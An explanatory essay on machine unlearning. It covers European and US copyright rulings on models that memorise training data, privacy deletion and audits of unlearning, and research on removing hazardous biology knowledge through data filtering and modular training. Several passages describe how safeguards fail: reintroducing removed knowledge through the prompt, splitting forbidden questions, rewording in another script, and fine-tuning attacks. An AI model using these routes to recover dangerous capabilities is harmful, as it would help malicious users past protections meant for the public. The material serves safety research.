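In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, a German collecting society, in a case against OpenAI about the lyrics of nine songs. ChatGPT had reproduced them, sometimes with small changes, in response to simple requests. Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* that the court inferred from these outputs that the model had memorised the lyrics, and held that this memorisation was itself a reproduction, even though the model stored probability values and not text. The EU's exception for text and data mining covered the preparation of the training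 data, but not the copies in the model.

The UK High Court reached a different result that month in Getty Images' claim against Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its main claim about training during the trial because, according to Tobitt (2025), it accepted that there was no evidence the training took place in the UK. It still argued that Stability AI was importing an infringing copy in the form of the model's parameters. *Getty Images v Stability AI* (Adde, 2026) reports that, on the evidence, the parameters had never contained or stored copies of Getty's photographs. Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims* adds that the court accepted that an intangible item can be an infringing "article", but required it to be or contain a reproduction.

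The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. GEMA had outputs that matched its lyrics, and the Munich court treated the ability to retrieve the lyrics as proof of a copy. The High Court found no stored copies, which left only the argument that exposure to infringing copies during training was enough. Both decisions were under appeal in 2026. The case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the German case as pending at the Higher Regional Court, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* lists Getty's Court of Appeal hearing for November.

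The EU's top court may not resolve the matter soon. In a Hungarian publisher's case against Google, the court's adviser, Advocate General Szpunar, concluded that training a language model involves acts of reproduction (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). But he advised the judges not to answer the questions about training, because there was no evidence that Google had used the publisher's articles for it (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). He did find that a chatbot may infringe publishers' rights in some circumstances by retrieving and reusing news articles as it answers. Unlearning could not prevent that, because the articles come from the web and not from the model.

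In American courts, the argument has mostly been about fair use. Verfassungsblog (2025) noted that two lower courts had accepted the defence for AI training. One of them, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, held that training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. The authors who sued had not alleged that infringing text reached users, and the judge noted that Anthropic had placed software between the model and its users to prevent this. Training is not always fair use, though. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training* (2026) reports that in September 2026 an appeals court upheld a ruling that Ross Intelligence had infringed copyright by training its legal research service on material from Westlaw, a rival owned by Thomson Reuters.

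US law allows courts to order the destruction of infringing copies, and the New York Times asked for the destruction of models trained on its articles when it sued OpenAI in 2023. The remedies in the cases above have been milder. Anthropic settled with the authors for $1.5 billion and agreed to destroy the pirated files, but not its models. The Munich court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics in its model and outputs, to disclose its use of them and the resulting revenue, and to pay damages. The court could fine the company up to €250,000 for each breach. The orders that Meese lists do not include destroying the model.

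Copyright claims may still require a form of unlearning. If the copy in the model is an infringement, an output filter does not remove it. OpenAI would have to retrain the model or edit it to remove the lyrics. Alternatively, it might move the model out of Germany, since the case summary describes the order as covering storage on infrastructure there. Getty's claim has a similar territorial gap. Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that only the downloadable version of Stable Diffusion enters the UK, while the web version runs on servers abroad. It also notes that the trial barely explored what would follow from a finding of infringement.

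### Checking what remains

Experiments can partly answer whether an edited model still contains the data. For *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) invented 400 people and gave each a birth year, blood type, postcode and social insurance number. They trained a language model on 6,400 questions and answers about these people until it had memorised the details, then tested five unlearning methods for removing some of them. An auditor who had full access to the edited model and knew the method used tried to recover those details.

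After one of the methods, a variant of gradient ascent, the model usually answered direct questions with nonsense that contained no postcode, but the auditor still recovered up to 97% of the supposedly forgotten postcodes. That is the most striking result, not an average across methods and types of data. An ordinary chatbot user also has far less access to the model than the auditor did, and the experiment used a model deliberately trained to memorise the facts. Even so, a person's postcode, like a phone number, can't be inferred from other people's, so the postcodes the auditor recovered must have been in the model. Quantisation, which earlier studies had used to restore forgotten knowledge, recovered little of this private information.

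An audit that relied on the model's ordinary answers would have missed those postcodes. Many auditors can see only those answers, as Ribero explained when Google Research announced a new statistical test in June 2026. The post thanks Mitchell for feedback. The usual test applies the formal definition of unlearning and flags any difference from a retrained model beyond the tolerance ε. The experiment with batch sizes showed that it also flags properly retrained models.

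The new test adds the original model to the comparison. Let O be the original model, U the edited one and R the one retrained without the forget set, and let d measure the distance between the distributions of their outputs. The test starts from the assumption that

d(U, R) ≤ d(U, O),

meaning that the edited model is at least as close to the retrained model as to the original. It reports a failure if the data contradict this. The table shows how often each test flagged a model after it was supposed to forget the ten pictures.

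| Method | Usual test, ε = 0 | Usual test, ε = 0.1 | New test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pruning | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| Selective synaptic dampening | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| Random labels | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Retraining, half the steps | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Retraining, different batch size | 100% | 40% | 0% |

With a small tolerance, the usual test always flagged a model that had never been trained on the pictures, but flagged pruning in only one run out of ten. Both retrained models passed the new test, and random labelling was the only approximate method that did. Ribero and colleagues used simplified versions of the approximate methods and warn against using these results to rank them.

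The test has two drawbacks for a regulator. First, it requires a retrained model for comparison. An auditor could retrain a small classifier, but could hardly retrain a large language model for every complaint. Second, an edited model can pass because it is closer to the retrained model than to the original, yet still retain part of what it was supposed to forget.

### When imperfect unlearning might be enough

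Deletion rules already make allowances for difficulty. A Californian business that deletes someone's data must also tell companies to which it sold the data to do the same, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, said in February 2025 that cost or practical difficulty may sometimes justify refusing a request that concerns an AI model, and that it would otherwise consider what reasonable solutions the developer had. The European Data Protection Board's opinion mentions letting people report personal data that a model has regurgitated, so that the developer can consider unlearning techniques.

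For Susan, a reasonable effort might mean that the company deletes the photographs it can find, leaves them out of the next model and meanwhile suppresses pictures of her. If the company misses one background photograph, a large fine or the deletion of the model would do little for her privacy and would greatly harm everyone else who relies on the model. Cooper and colleagues, who give similar advice on expectations, suggest judging suppression by how hard it is to extract the information afterwards, including when testers try to break the safeguards.

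The Munich court drew a similar line for outputs. It held OpenAI responsible for lyrics that appeared in response to simple prompts, but accepted that responsibility could shift to a user who provoked an output. On that approach, the 97% recovery rate would count much more against a company that publishes its model's parameters than against one that keeps its model on its own servers, because anyone who downloads the parameters has the same access as the auditor.

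Developers have moved towards suppression anyway. In July 2025 the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, brought together regulators and technical experts, including two of Mitchell's co-authors. Gray and Smith report that the experts presented most of the paper's mismatches and agreed that developers did not routinely use retraining or approximate removal to unlearn data. Most relied on filters. At least one expert objected that users can get around filters, and that what a model stores matters regardless of what it normally outputs.

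That objection is strongest where the training was unlawful. A filter can be a reasonable way to stop a generator from drawing Susan, but it doesn't address a company's use of her photographs without permission. If the company answers her deletion request with a filter, it should tell her that it still has a model trained on her photographs.

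## Removing dangerous capabilities from a model

In May 2024 Yoshua Bengio and other scientists published the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* for the AI summit in Seoul. They wrote that unlearning "can help to remove certain undesirable capabilities", such as those that could help malicious users carry out cyberattacks or make explosives, biological weapons or chemical weapons. Cooper and colleagues quote this passage as a notable example of the expectation they dispute.

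The current edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), is more cautious. It still describes unlearning as a targeted way to remove harmful capabilities that can make models "substantially safer", but warns that current algorithms can lack robustness and affect other capabilities. It presents removing harmful material before training as more promising, although it lists the cost of sorting huge datasets, filtering errors and the difficulty of judging whether a text is harmful out of context.

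### A toxic molecule and school chemistry

Suppose a developer wants a model to forget how to make a toxic molecule. Cooper and colleagues accept that some training data are harmful in themselves and that a developer can sometimes delete them. But a model could also derive formulas for toxic molecules from a high school chemistry course. Each lesson is innocuous, so it is unclear what belongs in the forget set. If the developer deletes only specialist papers, the model can still combine what remains. Deleting the whole course would also remove much legitimate chemistry.

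Even if the developer could draw the right boundary, a user could put the missing information back in the prompt. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues call this "ununlearning" in *UnUnlearning* (2024), which shares five of its nine authors with the position paper. In their example, a model has learned that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and that a zebra is big, striped and gallops. After the developer perfectly removes the concept of a tiger, the model still has the concept of a cat and still needs "big" and "striped" for zebras, so a user can define a tiger in one sentence and then ask questions about it.

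In symbols, let M be the original model and M̂ the model after unlearning. Ununlearning succeeds if a user finds some context c for which

M̂(c + x) ≈ M(x),

where x is a question about the removed subject. A better unlearning algorithm would not help, because the example already assumes a model that never encountered a tiger. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter prompts and answers. They expect filters to be imperfect too. A user can split a forbidden question into several harmless-looking ones, and a refusal may tell a malicious user which recipes are worth pursuing.

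The harm also depends on what the user already knows and does. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, a user has found a recipe elsewhere but cannot follow it, and the model explains the difficult parts. In another, the user lacks only the details of a single reaction, which are harmless on their own. The same explanation could help a chemistry student, which illustrates the paper's wider point that controlling outputs does not control their use. Companies' risk categories also take users' knowledge into account. The version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that the paper cites defined high risk partly by how much a model helps someone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course.

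Cooper and colleagues do not try to settle whether current models add much to what a search engine already offers. Their examples show that unlearning cannot guarantee safety, though it may still make some harms less likely.

### What a test of hazardous knowledge measures

Researchers often measure hazardous knowledge with WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which consists of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Experts wrote the biology questions, which cover facts that are harmless in themselves but related to dangerous work. A developer tests a model before and after unlearning and takes a lower score as a sign that the model has lost knowledge. Each question has four options, so guessing at random scores 25%.

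The scores need careful reading because O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. They therefore made two stricter versions. The first keeps the 868 questions that remained after they dropped every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone. The second has 1,076 questions and hides the list of options. The researchers calculate the model's probability for each answer separately, so the model cannot compare the answers.

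Better questions remove the shortcuts, but a low score can still mislead, because rewording a question may bring a suppressed fact back. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, showed this with harmless facts, including details about invented authors. In one example, they trained a model to forget a fact using Hindi questions written in the Latin alphabet. The probability of the correct answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001 when they asked in the Latin alphabet, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when they asked in the usual Hindi script.

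Skow and colleagues also tested RMU, an unlearning method that WMDP's creators introduced with the benchmark. When applied in one language, RMU achieved at least 90% removal in only 18% of the other languages, on average. Later training can also restore knowledge that a method has only suppressed. WMDP's questions test knowledge of isolated facts, so the benchmark does not measure whether a model can reason about information in the prompt or guide someone through practical work.

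### Filtering the training data

The best evidence that developers can remove hazardous knowledge comes from experiments that keep it out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues, mainly at the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text.

The filter relied on key terms that another language model extracted from 24,453 scientific documents related to biological threats. The stricter version discarded every training document that contained at least two of those terms, which removed 8.4% of documents from the main phase of training and 9.4% from a shorter final phase. The milder version passed suspicious documents from the final phase to a classifier, which cleared about half of them. The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training.

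The filtered models scored near chance on the version of the test without answer options. They scored above chance on the stricter multiple-choice version, but still below the unfiltered model. The researchers saw no loss of general knowledge or common-sense reasoning on standard benchmarks outside biology.

The effect also lasted when O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, using up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best methods applied after training. The researchers concede that 10,000 steps is not very many in absolute terms, but they expect good training material to be harder to obtain than additional training steps. They note that WMDP's documents and questions cost over $200,000 to produce.

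The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the ordinary biology test, only slightly above what the longest-answer trick scores. The models were weak for their size and had no training as chatbots. The results therefore show that filtering prevents a small model from learning specialist facts, but not whether a much stronger model could work those facts out from ordinary biology, which is the problem in the toxic-molecule example.

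### Confining knowledge to removable parts

A filtered model can't provide the hazardous knowledge to anyone, including vaccine researchers. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tried to avoid this with a method called GRAM. They added small modules to each layer of a language model, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. A larger core handles everything else.

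When the model trains on virology papers, the core and the virology module both process the text. Training always updates the module, but in the main experiment it updated the core only half the time. When the model trains on general text, training always updates the core, sometimes with a random module switched on, so that the core learns to work with or without the modules. Deleting the virology module afterwards removes most of what the model learned specifically from the virology papers. With four modules, one training run yields 16 combinations of capabilities.

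Roland and colleagues measured the results with a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.6 on virology means the model predicts virology text as well as an ordinary model did after 60% of its training. The ideal is 1 for subjects the developer keeps and 0 for those it removes. In practice the ratio for removed subjects stays well above 0, because a model can predict much of a virology paper just from knowing ordinary English. In a preliminary experiment on children's stories, GRAM scored 0.95 on the topics it kept, compared with 0.96 for separately filtered models. On one removed topic, GRAM scored 0.61 and filtering scored 0.65.

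GRAM also closely matched filtering in an 800-million-parameter model trained on real scientific papers. An unlearning method applied after training looked effective at first, but a little further training reversed most of its effect. GRAM had its largest advantage when the researchers labelled only half of the training data. A filter lets unlabelled virology papers through as general text, and its ratio on removed subjects was 0.85, compared with 0.60 for GRAM. GRAM probably did better because a module that already specialises in virology absorbs most of what the model learns from similar papers. Mitchell's REM method likewise steers the influence of corrupted images into neurons that the developer later discards.

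In tests on models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, filtering and GRAM both removed subjects more thoroughly in larger models, compared with unfiltered models of the same size. This is some evidence against the worry that larger models reconstruct what is missing. But leading models are far larger than 5 billion parameters, and the researchers measured how well models predict text, not what they can help someone do. They also warn that it may be impossible to cleanly separate dangerous capabilities from useful ones where the two overlap heavily.

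*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a related method with a trade-off between removing a subject cleanly and preserving the full-access version's ability in it. The setting that removed biology most cleanly gave the full-access version an 85% compute penalty on biology, meaning that most of the training on that subject was in effect wasted. A looser setting reduced the penalty to 30% but left more biology knowledge in the model after removal.

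### Which objections the experiments meet

These results answer the objection that unlearning only hides knowledge, since a filtered model never learned from the documents that the filter caught. The position paper stresses that removing data does not guarantee any change in outputs, but removing a broad slice of data greatly changed outputs on specialist biology. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works here because precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents. They do not expect it to work for general tendencies, such as toxic language or a willingness to comply with harmful requests, and other researchers have had mixed results when trying to filter these out.

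The experiments support the paper's doubts about editing a finished model. Filtering amounts to retraining from scratch, and GRAM, like structural removal, has to be in place from the start.

The problem of separating dangerous knowledge from acceptable knowledge is only partly solved. O'Brien and colleagues deleted too much, and say they did not address which knowledge is acceptable. Standard benchmarks showed little damage to the model, but they may miss losses that matter to a working biologist. GRAM still works when some labels are missing, but someone has to decide what counts as virology.

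The largest remaining gap is that filtered models can still use information supplied at the time of use. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, then gave the models under test each question with its abstract. The filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking, a further safeguard that trains a model to scramble its internal processing of hazardous text, made models much worse at using the abstracts. Combining it with filtering gave broader protection than either alone, but no combination withstood an attack that used both further training and supplied text.

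### Open-weight and hosted models

A hosted model runs on the developer's servers, so the developer can check prompts and answers, block accounts and fix weaknesses after release. Anyone can download and modify the parameters of an open-weight model. The model carries no filters of its own, and the developer can neither monitor its use nor recall it. Removing dangerous capabilities is therefore more valuable for open-weight models, but ununlearning is also harder to prevent, because the developer cannot see when somebody pastes the missing information into a prompt.

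The difference matters more as open-weight models improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts them less than a year behind the leading closed models, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the gap at only several months. The Singapore document describes careful selection of training data as the state of the art for making models resist tampering, and calls for more robust unlearning algorithms. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a set of recommendations on open-weight AI, calls unlearning an important frontier but describes such approaches as "early-stage and technically demanding".

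Developers of open-weight models report little about what they do to remove dangerous capabilities. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reviews the documentation of a range of models. Only three (OpenAI's gpt-oss, Nemotron-Nano and Phi-4) have at least a paragraph on filtering data for safety, and some of those passages are about later stages of training. None of the documentation mentions training models to resist tampering. OpenAI did test versions of gpt-oss that it had trained for harmful uses, and reported that they stayed below its threshold for high capability.

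Developers of hosted models increasingly combine several safeguards, an approach known as defence in depth. A typical system has a model trained to refuse harmful requests, filters on prompts and answers, and monitoring of use. Each layer can fail, and sophisticated attackers given ten attempts still got past safeguards about half the time, according to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Removing hazardous knowledge adds protection if the other layers fail or if someone steals the model's parameters. As of December 2025, no such theft had been publicly confirmed, according to the report's 2026 edition.

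### Lower risk without a guarantee

Partial removal probably lowers risk, but how much depends on the user. It should reduce risk most for someone with little training who relies on what the model already knows, and much less for an expert who has the relevant papers. The difficult case is a person who has found a dangerous text but cannot follow it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a model can find such a text with a search tool, a person usually can too, so the model adds little. Cooper and colleagues' recipe example suggests that the model adds more than this, because it may be able to explain the text.

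The test with abstracts does not settle this disagreement, because O'Brien and colleagues asked for questions that a non-expert could easily answer with the abstract at hand. The filtered models' success shows that they can find an answer in a text, but not that they can help a novice understand a difficult one. A more informative experiment would have novices work through hard but harmless material, some with a filtered model and some with an unfiltered one.

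The benefit of filtering also depends on which other models are available. Removing virology from one model changes little if people can download a similar open-weight model without filtering. Filtering protects more when most developers of capable open-weight models adopt it, but sparse documentation makes it hard to know how many have.

The drawbacks of removal are easier to limit for hosted models. A provider could switch on a virology module for approved laboratories, or give them access to a database of specialist papers, while other users get the restricted version. Researchers who download a filtered open-weight model have to supply the papers themselves, and anyone else who has the papers can do the same.
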